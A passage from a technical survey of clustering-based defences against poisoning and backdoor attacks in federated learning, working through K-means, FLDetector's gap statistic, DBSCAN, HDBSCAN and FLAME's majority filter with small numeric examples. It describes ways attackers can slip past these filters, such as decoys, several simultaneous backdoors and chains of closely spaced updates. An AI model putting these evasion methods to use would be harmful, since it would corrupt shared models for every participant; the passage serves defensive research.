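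Extreme points also arise without any attacker. *RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) describes K-means as extremely sensitive to outliers and notes that non-IID data make outliers more likely. Its backdoor defence reduces updates to two dimensions with PCA before running K-means. Before clustering, it adds up each client's distances to all the others and removes any client whose total is more than ten times the median.

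That test can catch a lone decoy among 100 clients, but not a group of ten. If $m$ of $n$ clients are together at a very distant point, their totals are about $(n-m)/m$ times the median. The ratio is 10.1 for nine clients in 100, just over the limit, and 9 for ten. The test also cannot distinguish a decoy from an honest client, so it would remove three honest clients in 100 if their data put them far enough away.

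Outliers can even help K-means. Wang and colleagues ran a backdoor attack with 40 attackers among 100 clients, first with the attackers' updates at normal size and then with them scaled up 100 times. The model was slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs under the scaled-up attack (90.2% vs. 89.1% on MNIST, and 68.6% vs. 66.1% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer). At normal size, K-means split the honest updates across more than one cluster, and the defence kept only some of them. Scaling moved the attackers' updates so far away that the differences among honest clients were tiny by comparison. K-means then put the honest clients together, but a careful attacker would avoid scaling its updates this much.

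Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant several backdoors in the same round, using a different group of clients for each. If there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, the honest clients and the groups of attackers cannot all have separate clusters. In their example, one group of attackers plants a backdoor and another sends random models as a distraction. K-means with two clusters then puts all the poisoned models in a cluster that also contains honest ones.

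With two backdoors and only two clusters, at least two of the three groups (two attacking and one honest) must share a cluster, which will probably harm the model. K-means might instead put both attacking groups together and leave the honest clients in their own cluster, as the server wants. By the formula for merging, this happens when the two attacking groups are small and close to each other. An attacker who knows the defence can prevent it by pushing the two groups' updates in opposite directions. The problem doesn't depend on non-IID data, so a server has reason to distrust a fixed $k = 2$ even if all its clients have similar data.

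### Label flipping with IID and non-IID data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, looked directly at how differing data change the picture. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The attackers relabelled two of the classes as a third. Li and colleagues then used PCA to plot the clients' updates in three dimensions under three conditions:

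- With IID data and no attack, all the clients lay close together.
- With IID data and label flipping, the honest clients stayed close together and the attackers lay a noticeable distance away.
- With non-IID data and label flipping, even the honest clients were far apart, and Li and colleagues could not pick out the attackers without further information.

K-means with two clusters would probably do well in the second plot. In the third, it would face a problem like that of the eleven clients on the line, but with more groups. The non-IID split puts the clients into four groups of five, and each client gets 90% of its data from the few classes its group favours. The five attackers make up one of these groups. Even a perfect clustering would therefore produce four clusters of equal size, and the server could not find the honest clients by looking for the largest.

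The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues judged the plots by eye. They did not run K-means or any other clustering algorithm on them, so there is no score for how well the attackers separate. They also show no plot of non-IID data without an attack. Since the attackers have their own mix of classes as well as false labels, we cannot tell from the third plot how much of their position comes from the poisoning. The data split is also severe, and a milder one might have left the attackers visible, as a moderately uneven split did in one of the tests by Jebreel and colleagues.

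### More clusters

Allowing more clusters partly fixes this. With $k = 3$, K-means correctly divides the eleven clients into six ordinary clients, three unusual honest ones and two attackers, and $W$ falls to 0.73. If the server keeps the largest cluster, it now rejects both attackers, but it still rejects the three unusual honest clients. Both small groups lie at a distance from the majority, and their positions do not show which one is malicious.

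The improvement also depends on choosing exactly three clusters. With $k = 4$, K-means splits the ordinary clients in half, and the clusters have 3, 3, 3 and 2 members. No cluster has a majority, so a server following Auror's rule would treat every client as suspicious. The sum of squares doesn't reveal the mistake, because the best achievable $W$ never rises as $k$ grows. Here it falls from 0.73 to 0.19, and it would reach zero if every client had its own cluster.

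The right number of clusters depends on how many kinds of honest client there are, which the server does not know. It can also change from round to round as the server picks different clients. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, say there must be enough clusters to capture real variation but not so many that the groups fragment. Their defence first estimates which classes each client holds, groups clients by those estimates, and then looks for attackers within the groups.

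Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested *RFLBAT* on MNIST with Dirichlet parameters from 0.1 to 2, and the defence performed worst at 0.1, the most uneven setting. They explain that uneven data split the clients into more, smaller clusters. The defence chose a cluster of honest clients but left other honest clients out. Results above 0.1 were similar, and the attack success rate stayed low throughout, so the harm was mainly the loss of honest updates.

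Using more clusters can even let a small number of attackers take control when honest clients hold many different kinds of data. Suppose 90 honest clients hold ten kinds of data, with nine clients for each kind, and ten attackers all send nearly the same update. A perfect clustering with $k = 11$ gives ten honest clusters of nine and one malicious cluster of ten. A server that keeps the largest cluster then accepts only the attackers' updates, although attackers make up 10% of the clients.

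### The gap statistic in FLDetector

The server can also let the data decide how many clusters there are. The gap statistic compares the clustering of the real points with the clustering of random points that have no groups in them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use it as follows:

1. Rescale the clients' values to run from 0 to 1. For each $k$ from 1 to 10, run K-means and record the sum of squares $W_k$.
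2. Generate $B = 20$ sets of random points spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with as many points as there are clients. Run K-means on each and record its sum of squares $W^*_{kb}$.
3. Compute the gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log W^*_{kb} - \log W_k$$

4. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k) \geq \mathrm{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation among the 20 sets.

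A large gap means the real points are much more tightly grouped than random ones would be. The test stops when adding another cluster does not widen the gap by more than chance would explain.

If the test finds only one cluster, *FLDetector* accepts every client. This avoids the forced split when honest clients are alike. For the seven evenly spaced clients, going from one cluster to two divides $W$ by four, roughly as it would for random points, so the test finds a single cluster.

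This test does not help when honest clients differ. For the nine honest clients on the line, with no attackers present, going from one cluster to two reduces $W$ from 185.0 to 0.72, a factor of 257, whereas nine evenly spaced points would give a factor of four. The test correctly finds more than one cluster, because the clients do form two groups, but this does not mean that one of them is malicious.

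*FLDetector* uses the test only to decide whether there is more than one cluster. If there is, the server runs K-means again with $k = 2$, however many clusters the test found. *FLAegis* (2025), a later defence, describes the procedure in the same way. On the positions of the eleven clients, this would again group the attackers with the majority.

However, Zhang and colleagues do not apply K-means to the positions of updates. They cluster a suspicion score that measures how predictable each client is over time. In round $t$, the server predicts client $i$'s update from the previous one:

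$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the shared model, and $\hat{H}^t$ is an estimate of how gradients respond to such changes. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual updates, divided by the sum of these distances over all clients and averaged over the last ten rounds. The method treats the cluster with the higher average score as malicious. An honest client with unusual data may send updates that are far from the others but still easy to predict, so it need not get a high score.

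This change of input matters more than the gap statistic. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the gap statistic and two-way K-means but scored clients by the length of their updates. They tested both versions on FEMNIST against a backdoor attack that keeps poisoned updates close to the honest ones, with 28% of clients malicious and plain averaging on the server. The full *FLDetector* caught every attacker and wrongly rejected 10% of the honest clients. The length-based version caught no attackers and rejected 93% of the honest clients. It had separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels, presumably because the attackers' updates were shorter. *MARS* also uses a variant of K-means successfully, on backdoor scores rather than raw weights.

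Prediction does not fully remove the effect of differing data. The server uses a single estimate $\hat{H}^t$ for all clients, so its predictions should be worse for a client whose data are unlike the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers, but only for IID data and a simple attack that reverses the honest update. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, detection became less accurate once the data were uneven enough, and how uneven depended on the attack. Against a scaled-up backdoor on FEMNIST, with plain averaging, *FLDetector* caught all the attackers but also rejected 20% of the honest clients, or about 43 of 216. These mistakes last because *FLDetector* removes flagged clients and restarts training without them.

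## How HDBSCAN forms clusters and marks noise

Density-based methods do not need the number of clusters in advance. They form clusters where points lie close together, and they can leave a point far from all the others unclustered. HDBSCAN, which *FLAME* and *FreqFed* use, extends DBSCAN, an older and simpler method.

### DBSCAN and its fixed radius

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced DBSCAN in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. It has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points, and sorts the points by these rules:

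1. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points, counting itself, lie within ε of it.
2. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, as do core points that a chain of such steps connects.
3. A point that is not a core point but lies within ε of one joins its cluster as a border point.
4. All remaining points are noise.

The earlier example has eleven clients on a line: six ordinary honest clients from 0 to 1.0, three unusual honest clients at 10, 10.1 and 10.2, and two attackers at −2 and −1.9. With ε = 0.25 and a minimum of two points, DBSCAN finds exactly these three groups without the server specifying the number of groups.

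The server did have to choose the radius, and a radius that works in one round can fail in another. Suppose the clients keep the same arrangement but the whole picture grows or shrinks:

| Distances between clients | Result with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Ten times larger | No clusters; all eleven clients are noise |
| As before | Six ordinary clients; three unusual clients; two attackers |
| Ten times smaller | Six ordinary clients together with both attackers; three unusual clients |

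Real updates do change scale in this way. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates got shorter during training on three datasets. The effect is stronger if the server compares full weights by cosine distance, because those distances vary roughly with the square of the changes. Halving every change divides the distances by about four.

Adjusting the radius in every round would not always help, because groups in the same round can differ in density. Suppose the three unusual clients lie at 10, 12 and 14. The radius ε must be at least 2 to connect them, but the gap between the attackers and the ordinary clients is only 1.9. Any radius that keeps the unusual clients together therefore also merges the attackers with the majority.

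### From distances to a tree of merges

HDBSCAN doesn't require choosing a radius. In effect, it runs DBSCAN at every radius and selects the clusters that persist over a wide range of radii. Campello, Moulavi and Sander proposed it in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates*, and McInnes and Healy made it faster in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017). Nguyen and colleagues follow the procedure in the hdbscan software library.

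The method starts by estimating how crowded each point's surroundings are. The core distance of a point $a$, written $\text{core}_k(a)$, is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The library calls $k$ `min_samples` and does not count the point itself. A small core distance means that $a$ lies in a dense region. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance $d(a,b)$ between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

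$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

HDBSCAN usually leaves the distance between two points in a dense region unchanged, but it treats an isolated point as at least its own core distance away from every other point. This makes a single stray point between two groups less likely to link them.

*FLAME* sets `min_samples` to 1, which removes this protection. The core distance is then the distance to the nearest neighbour, so $d(a,b)$ is at least as large as the core distances of $a$ and $b$, and the maximum is always $d(a,b)$. HDBSCAN therefore builds its tree from the plain distances, which makes this part of the method identical to single linkage, an older technique that repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest gap between them.

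Next, HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. It can start from any point and repeatedly add the shortest link from the tree to a point outside it. For the eleven clients with `min_samples` = 1, the tree connects neighbours along the line, with three links of length 0.1, five of length 0.2, one of 1.9 and one of 9.0.

Taking these links from shortest to longest gives a hierarchy of merges:

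- At 0.1, the two attackers join each other, and the three unusual clients form a group.
- At 0.2, the six ordinary clients form a group.
- At 1.9, the attackers join the ordinary clients.
- At 9.0, the unusual clients join everyone else.

Cutting this hierarchy at a single distance would give the same clusters as DBSCAN with that radius, except that border points would count as noise (*A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, 2019). HDBSCAN can instead cut each branch at a different distance.

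### Selecting clusters from the tree

HDBSCAN now works through the hierarchy from the top down, where large groups split into smaller ones as the distance shrinks. If both parts of a split have at least $m$ points, where $m$ is the minimum cluster size, they become two new clusters. If only one part is large enough, it continues as the same cluster and the other points drop out. The result is a much smaller tree, called the condensed tree.

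To compare clusters, HDBSCAN uses $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, which rises as the distance shrinks. The stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$\sigma(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \left(\lambda_x - \lambda_{\text{birth}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the value of λ at which the cluster first appears, and $\lambda_x$ is the value at which point $x$ leaves it, because the point drops out or the cluster splits. A cluster scores highly if it has many points that stay together over a wide range of λ.

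With a minimum cluster size of 2 and `min_samples` = 1, the eleven clients produce these clusters:

| Cluster | λ at birth | λ when its clients leave | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven clients | 0 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary clients and attackers (8) | 0.11 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| Unusual honest clients (3) | 0.11 | 10 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary honest clients (6) | 0.53 | 5 | 26.8 |
| Attackers (2) | 0.53 | 10 | 18.9 |

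HDBSCAN works up from the bottom of the tree and keeps a parent cluster only if it is more stable than its children combined. The cluster of eight has a stability of 3.3, while its two children total about 46, so HDBSCAN keeps the children. The same comparison rules out the cluster of all eleven. The final clusters are six ordinary honest clients, three unusual honest clients and two attackers. HDBSCAN finds the same three clusters if the unusual clients lie at 10, 12 and 14, where no single DBSCAN radius works.

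These are the same groups that K-means finds with $k = 3$, but here the server did not have to know the right number of clusters. HDBSCAN labels the clusters with arbitrary numbers, so its output does not show which one is malicious. A server that keeps only the largest cluster, as Fereidooni and colleagues do, would again discard the three unusual honest clients along with the attackers.

High stability also doesn't show that a cluster is honest. The attackers can raise their cluster's stability by making their updates more similar to each other. If their updates were −1.91 and −1.9, the cluster's stability would rise from 18.9 to 199, far above that of either honest cluster.

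### Which clients become noise

A client is noise if it belongs to none of the selected clusters. Suppose a twelfth client, also honest, lies at position 5. When the distance shrinks to 5.0, this client separates from the unusual clients, but it stays with the ordinary clients and the attackers until it drops out alone at 4.0. The ordinary clients and the attackers later split into two clusters, and HDBSCAN selects both. The twelfth client belongs to neither, so it is noise.

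Without the attackers, the same client would not be noise. It would still drop out at 4.0, but the ordinary clients would not split afterwards in a way that changes which cluster HDBSCAN selects. HDBSCAN would select the larger cluster that the client dropped out of, and a point that drops out of a selected cluster still counts as a member. Whether a client is noise therefore depends partly on how the other clients are arranged.

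### Minimum cluster size and min_samples

The minimum cluster size sets how many points a group needs to count as a cluster, while `min_samples` sets how many nearby neighbours a point needs to lie in a dense region. The two settings are easy to confuse because they often have the same value. Campello and colleagues suggest using one number for both, according to *FISHDBC* (2019), and the hdbscan library does so if the user sets only the minimum cluster size.

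The right grouping of the eleven clients depends on both settings:

| Minimum cluster size | `min_samples` | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Six ordinary; three unusual; two attackers |
| 2 | 2 | Six ordinary with both attackers; three unusual |
| 3 | 1 | Six ordinary with both attackers; three unusual |

With `min_samples` = 2, each attacker has only one close neighbour, the other attacker. The second-nearest is the honest client at 0, so the attackers' core distances are 2.0 and 1.9. Their mutual reachability distance is therefore 2.0, although their updates are only 0.1 apart. As the distance threshold shrinks, the attackers drop out of the group of eight one at a time and never form a cluster of two. With a minimum cluster size of 3 instead, they drop out together but are too few to form a cluster. Either way, HDBSCAN selects the group of eight and counts the attackers as members.

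The library also gives each point a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it belongs to its cluster. In both cases, the attackers score about 0.1 and the clients in the middle of the ordinary group score 1. A server could reject members with low scores, but that would reject honest clients too. With a minimum cluster size of 3 and `min_samples` = 1, the honest client at 5 would score 0.05, less than the attackers.

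Tian (2022) advises in *FLVoogd*, a thesis on private and robust federated learning, that `min_samples` can be 1 if the plain distances already show the groups clearly. They do for the eleven clients, but a server cannot count on this when attackers choose where their updates lie.

### Chains of updates and isolated clients

Density-based methods can join two distant points if enough others lie between them. McInnes and Healy describe this chaining effect as a common criticism of single linkage. For example, if DBSCAN uses ε = 1 and a minimum of two points, the attackers at −2 and −1.9 are separate from the ordinary clients. Adding just one attacker at −0.95 makes DBSCAN merge the two groups, because the new point is within 1 of both.

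HDBSCAN is harder to defeat with a single client, because it can still separate the groups at a smaller distance. But several attackers can space their updates as closely as the honest ones. Suppose five attackers replace the original two and send updates at −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1.0. Together with the six honest updates, these form a row from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. HDBSCAN puts all eleven in one cluster, and their average is 0 instead of the honest average of 0.5. Setting `min_samples` to 2 does not help, because the attackers' updates are as dense as the honest ones.

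Such a chain limits the attackers, since updates near the honest ones do less damage and a chain that reaches farther takes more clients. It can still defeat the *FLAME* filter, which accepts only a cluster with more than half the clients. Nguyen and colleagues tested 200 clients, including 80 attackers whose updates bridged the gap to the honest ones. Each attacker had a random share of poisoned data between 5% and 20%. Used alone, the filter rejected no attackers, and only 33% of the clients it accepted were honest. These figures imply that it accepted all 80 attackers but only about 40 of the 120 honest clients.

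Honest clients may be marked as noise if their data differ so much that their updates have no close neighbours. Attackers can avoid this by coordinating. With a minimum cluster size of 2 and `min_samples` = 1, two attackers who send almost identical updates can form a cluster, while an honest client with unique data may be marked as noise.

### Computing cost and encrypted updates

HDBSCAN normally computes the distance between every pair of clients, which means 4,950 distances for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Each distance involves every coordinate that the server compares. For 100 clients, K-means with two clusters computes only 200 distances per pass. McInnes and Healy's faster version of HDBSCAN uses search structures to avoid computing every distance. But according to the library's documentation, one of these structures, the kd-tree, works well only when the points have few dimensions,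 so it is unlikely to help with vectors of millions of weights.

An ordinary server can handle this computation for 100 clients. The computation becomes much heavier when clients' individual updates have to stay private, as in the encrypted version of *FLAME*, which uses two servers. Each client splits its weights into two shares that add up to the real values and sends one share to each server. The servers then jointly compute the distances, clusters and average. Neither server can see a client's weights unless the two collude.

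The encrypted version replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN because building the minimum spanning tree under encryption takes too much computation. It finds the radius ε by binary search, so ε doesn't have to stay fixed throughout training. The substitution reduced accuracy only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the encrypted version caught every poisoned model, while the unencrypted version missed some.

The main drawback is that encryption made *FLAME* up to about a thousand times slower. For the word-prediction model with 20 million weights and 100 clients, the servers needed 22,082 seconds, or about six hours, for each round. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are not always connected, so rounds involve delays anyway. But a hundred such rounds would take 25 days of server time.

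More recent figures come from Yordanov (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis that also replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN. Its encryption protects against servers that actively break the rules, as well as those that merely try to learn from what they receive. Yordanov ran it on one workstation with simulated network delays and measured its speed, but did not test it against poisoning:

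| Clients | Weights | Time per round | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 6.4 s | 0.38 GB |
| 10 | 300,000 | 19.4 s | 1.15 GB |
| 50 | 100,000 | 55.0 s | 8.29 GB |

With 50 clients, computing the cosine distances between long vectors took 41 of the 55 seconds, while DBSCAN itself took 0.05 seconds, so a faster clustering algorithm would barely help. Revealing the distances and the lengths of the updates to the servers reduced the total only to 53.1 seconds, and Yordanov concludes that this saving does not justify the loss of privacy.

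The time needed to compute the distances grows with the square of the number of clients and linearly with the number of weights. If that held at larger scales, computing the distances alone for 100 clients and 20 million weights would take about nine hours and 6.4 terabytes of traffic per round. This is only roughly comparable to the six hours for *FLAME*, because the hardware and the level of protection differ.

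Yordanov suggests comparing only selected layers or a compressed version of each update. Either would reduce the computation but, like defences that check only the last layer, could let attackers hide the poisoning in whatever is left out of the comparison.

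## Requiring a cluster to hold more than half the clients

With a small minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN can return several clusters, and the server has to decide which of them to trust. *FLAME* avoids that decision by setting the minimum so high that there can be only one cluster. In each round, Nguyen and colleagues filter the models from the $n$ participating clients as follows:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of models.
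2. Run HDBSCAN on these distances with a minimum cluster size of $n/2 + 1$ and `min_samples` = 1.
3. Accept every client in the resulting cluster.
4. Reject every client that HDBSCAN marks as noise.

Only the accepted models go into the average. With 100 clients, the minimum cluster size is 51. For an odd number of clients, $n/2 + 1$ is not a whole number. The smallest whole number above half is then $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$, which is 6 for 11 clients.

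This use of the setting is unusual, because the hdbscan parameter guide advises choosing the smallest group that the user would want to count as a cluster. Nguyen and colleagues choose 51 so that a cluster's size is also a reason to trust it, and they don't claim that groups of 50 clients are too small to be real clusters.

### The labelling rule inside the setting

A clustering defence normally groups the clients first and labels the groups afterwards. *FLAME* needs no separate labelling rule because it sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to more than half the clients. Any cluster that HDBSCAN returns therefore contains a majority, which the server presumes is honest. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with one backdoor group and one group of random models. With an ordinary minimum size, HDBSCAN finds three clusters. With the larger minimum, it returns only the honest cluster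 and treats both malicious groups as noise.

The presumption is stronger than the threat model justifies. If most clients are honest, it doesn't follow that the members of every large group are honest. With $k$ attackers, the only guarantee is that the accepted cluster contains at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - k$ honest clients. The attackers' share of the accepted clients is therefore at most

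$$\frac{k}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1} < \frac{2k}{n}$$

The filter can increase the attackers' share, but always to less than double. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, they can make up at most 10 of 51 accepted clients, or about 20%. If 40 are malicious, they can make up at most about 78%. The actual share depends on where the updates lie.

### Why only one cluster can exist

Two separate groups cannot both hold more than half the clients. HDBSCAN creates new clusters only when both sides of a split reach the minimum size, so with this setting it never creates any. The condensed tree therefore has a single cluster, the root, which starts with all the clients and loses some as the distance threshold falls.

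By default, the hdbscan library does not select the root as a cluster. According to its *API Reference*, a user who wants a single cluster has to set `allow_single_cluster` to True. Without this option, HDBSCAN would mark every client as noise in every round, and the server would have nothing to average. Nguyen and colleagues name only the minimum cluster size and `min_samples` when they describe HDBSCAN, so a programmer rebuilding the filter from the paper has to discover `allow_single_cluster` independently.

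Selecting the root also changes which clients count as members. In any other selected cluster, a client that drops out early still belongs to the cluster. Applying that rule to the root would make the filter accept everyone. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with its own version of HDBSCAN, *_tree.pyx* instead keeps only the clients that leave the root at the highest value of λ, meaning at the smallest distance, and marks the others as noise. McInnes's *hdbscan tree*, the corresponding file in the original library, uses the same rule.

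As long as at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ clients remain together in the root, smaller groups that separate from it become noise. Eventually the remaining group splits into two parts that are both too small, and all its members leave the root at once. The filter accepts these clients. Because `min_samples` = 1 makes HDBSCAN use the plain distances, the accepted group consists of more than half the clients, linked by steps of at most $\varepsilon^*$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the smallest distance for which such a group exists. The filter rejects everyone else.

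DBSCAN with a radius of $\varepsilon^*$ and a low minimum number of points would find the same group. This may be why the encrypted version of *FLAME* loses so little accuracy when it uses DBSCAN.

In every round, this procedure finds the densest majority of clients, meaning the one that can be linked by the shortest steps. It does so whether there are 40 attackers or none, because it doesn't test whether any client is malicious.

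### The eleven clients with a minimum size of 6

As the distance threshold falls, the eleven clients from the earlier example (six ordinary honest clients, three unusual honest clients and two attackers) separate like this:

| Distance threshold | Linked groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 or more | All eleven clients | 11 |
| 1.9 up to 9.0 | Six ordinary with both attackers; three unusual | 8 |
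| 0.2 up to 1.9 | Six ordinary; three unusual; two attackers | 6 |
| 0.1 up to 0.2 | Three unusual; two attackers; the ordinary clients are all separate | 3 |

The last group with at least six members consists of the six ordinary clients, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.2$. The filter accepts these six and rejects both attackers and the three unusual honest clients. Running K-means with two clusters and keeping the larger one rejected the same three honest clients but accepted both attackers.

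The filter also does better than K-means on two earlier examples. In one, six honest clients are spread from 0 to 10 and three attackers lie close together just above 13. The other has the six ordinary clients, the usual two attackers, and a third attacker that sends a decoy at 100.

| Example | K-means, larger of two clusters | HDBSCAN, majority cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven clients | Accepts both attackers; rejects 3 of 9 honest clients | Rejects both attackers; rejects 3 of 9 honest clients |
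| Spread-out honest group, three attackers | Accepts all three attackers; rejects 4 of 6 honest clients | Rejects all three attackers; accepts all honest clients |
| Two attackers and a decoy | Accepts two attackers; accepts all honest clients | Rejects all three attackers; accepts all honest clients |

Unlike K-means, the majority filter depends only on the gaps between neighbouring clients, so a decoy at 100 affects it no more than one at 20.

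Even when the filter rejects every attacker, it can produce a poor average if it also rejects honest clients. Nine of the eleven clients are honest, and their average is 3.7. The six accepted clients average 0.5, while all eleven, attackers included, average 2.7. On this one coordinate, the server would have come closer to the honest average by not filtering. Closeness to the honest average is not the only measure of a filter, though, since a few poisoned updates can plant a backdoor without moving the average very far.

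### Sensitivity to one client

The result for the eleven clients depends on how the server rounds the minimum cluster size. If it rounded 6.5 up to 7 instead of down to 6, the six ordinary clients would be too few to form a cluster. The last group large enough would be the group of eight, so the filter would accept both attackers.

The same thing happens if the client at 1.0 misses the round. There are now ten clients and the minimum is still 6, but only five ordinary clients remain. The filter accepts those five with both attackers and rejects the three unusual honest clients, just as K-means did. Eight of the ten clients are honest, so the benign-majority assumption holds, but the filter still fails because no majority of the clients is both honest and closely linked. When there are fewer ordinary clients than the minimum, the filter adds the nearest other clients, and here the attackers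 are nearer than the unusual honest clients.

Nguyen and colleagues say that *FLAME* makes no specific assumptions about the distribution of the clients' data. Their analysis allows honest models to come from several distributions, but it considers only what happens to poisoned models, whether they are close to the honest ones or far from them. However, the filter needs more than half of all clients to be honest and to have fairly similar updates.

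If the server left the second setting, `min_samples`, unset, the hdbscan library would also use 6 for it. Each of the eleven clients would then need six near neighbours to count as in a dense region. An ordinary client has only five ordinary neighbours, so its sixth is an attacker. The accepted group would contain five ordinary clients and the attacker at −1.9, while the honest client at 1.0 would become noise. Setting `min_samples` to 1 avoids this.

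### Several attacks at once

The main benefit over K-means is that the server doesn't have to guess the number of groups. Suppose 60 honest clients form one group and 40 attackers plant eight different backdoors, with five clients working on each. K-means would need nine clusters to separate them, but only five if the attackers switched to four backdoors in the next round. With a minimum cluster size of 51, HDBSCAN labels all 40 attackers as noise in both rounds, as long as each group of attackers lies farther from the honest clients than the honest clients lie from one another. Nguyen and colleagues tested one, two, four and eight backdoors with 40 attackers among 100 clients, and the filter admitted no attackers in any test.

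The requirement also prevents a small group of attackers from forming their own cluster. With a minimum cluster size of 6, the two attackers among the eleven clients are too few, however similar their updates are.

The majority filter also helps in the earlier example, where 90 honest clients form ten groups of nine and ten attackers form a group of their own. A server that keeps the largest group accepts only the attackers. The majority filter has to join several groups to reach 51 clients, so at least 41 of the clients it accepts are honest. It may also accept the attackers, but they cannot control the average.

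### Rejections when nobody attacks

Nguyen and colleagues' filter rejects honest clients when there is no attack, as do the two-group defences they criticise. The filter accepts a group whose next split would produce two parts, each holding at most half the clients. With an odd number of clients, two such parts can't include everyone, so the filter always rejects at least one client unless some distances are exactly equal. With 100 clients, it accepts everyone only if the first split produces two groups of exactly 50.

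That special case explains why Nguyen and colleagues found that the filter accepted every model when exactly half the clients were malicious. If the honest and malicious models separate into two groups of 50, neither reaches the minimum of 51, so the only group large enough contains all 100 clients.

At the other extreme, the filter can reject up to 49 of 100 honest clients. Suppose ten honest clients lie on a line, and the gaps between neighbours grow steadily from 0.10 to 0.18. No gap is twice as wide as another, so a person looking at the plot would see one group. As the threshold falls below 0.18, the client at the sparse end drops out. The next one drops out below 0.17, and so on until six are left. The filter accepts these six and rejects the other four. K-means with two clusters would reject the same four.

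The appendix on HDBSCAN in the *FLAME* paper describes a more lenient rule, in which HDBSCAN calculates a stability value for every linked group of at least $n/2 + 1$ clients and returns the most stable group. This rule would select the same six of the eleven clients, but it could accept all ten of the evenly thinning clients. If a group's stability is its size multiplied by the range of λ over which it stays unchanged, the full group of ten scores about 56 and each smaller group about 3. However, Nguyen and colleagues say they follow the implementation by McInnes and colleagues, and the library's code does not make this comparison.

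The results of an independent test are consistent with the stricter rule. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) ran *FLAME* with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and found that it wrongly rejected 31.4% to 32.0% of the honest clients on four image datasets. Rejecting five of the 16 honest clients would give a rate of 31.3%, which suggests that the filter accepted little more than its minimum of 11 clients in nearly every round.

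These losses do little harm if the rejected clients' data are like everyone else's. Nguyen and colleagues tested *FLAME* with only honest clients, training a separate model on network traffic from each of six types of household device. *FLAME* needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without a defence. But Nguyen and colleagues divided each type's traffic among the clients, so the accepted clients probably had data much like the rejected clients'.

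### Minority data excluded again and again

The three unusual clients among the eleven would contribute nothing to the shared model for as long as their updates stayed far from the rest. *FLAME* treats each round separately and keeps no record of which clients it has rejected. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets the filter handle clients joining and leaving, but it also prevents the server from detecting that it has rejected the same clients 50 times in a row.

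Selecting clients at random doesn't help much. Suppose 30 of 100 honest clients share a distinct kind of data, the other 70 are alike, and the server picks ten clients at random in each round. If the two kinds of client form tight, well-separated groups, the filter accepts clients from the smaller group only when it supplies at least five of the ten. That happens in about 14% of rounds. In about 4% of rounds, the smaller group supplies six or more, and the filter rejects the clients from the larger group instead.

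A false alarm can have consequences beyond a missed round for the people or organisations behind these clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to a client's reputation, exclusion from future tasks and the loss of payments for taking part. *FLAME* itself imposes none of these penalties, but an operator could easily impose them on clients that it flags. A hospital might then lose access to the project because it treats an unusual group of patients.

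### CLIP-Fed and other defences with the same setting

CLIP-Fed, the defence by Gai and colleagues that applies PCA before HDBSCAN, adopts the majority requirement from *FLAME*. The server sets the minimum cluster size to at least 50% of the clients and averages the models in the resulting cluster. Gai and colleagues justify this as *FLAME* does, on the grounds that most clients are honest, and acknowledge that some malicious models may remain in the cluster.

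The wording allows a minimum cluster size of exactly half the clients, which is one client too few for the argument to hold. With 100 clients and a minimum of 50, HDBSCAN could return two clusters of 50, and the server would again have to decide which one to trust. This case is rare, but a minimum of 51 rules it out with no real drawback.

Unlike *FLAME*, CLIP-Fed also weights each accepted client by the size of its dataset, which an attacker who passes the filter could misreport.

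Gai and colleagues consider earlier clustering defences too dependent on clients having similar data. They keep the majority rule but repair the shared model after averaging, using generated images and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The repair can weaken a backdoor that gets through, and training on images of every class may restore some of what the model missed. It cannot recover what was specific to the rejected clients' data.

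Abacha and colleagues also start from a majority cluster, but only as a first guess. They expect the rejected group to contain many honest clients when clients' data differ, so a second stage re-examines both groups and can move clients from either group to the other.

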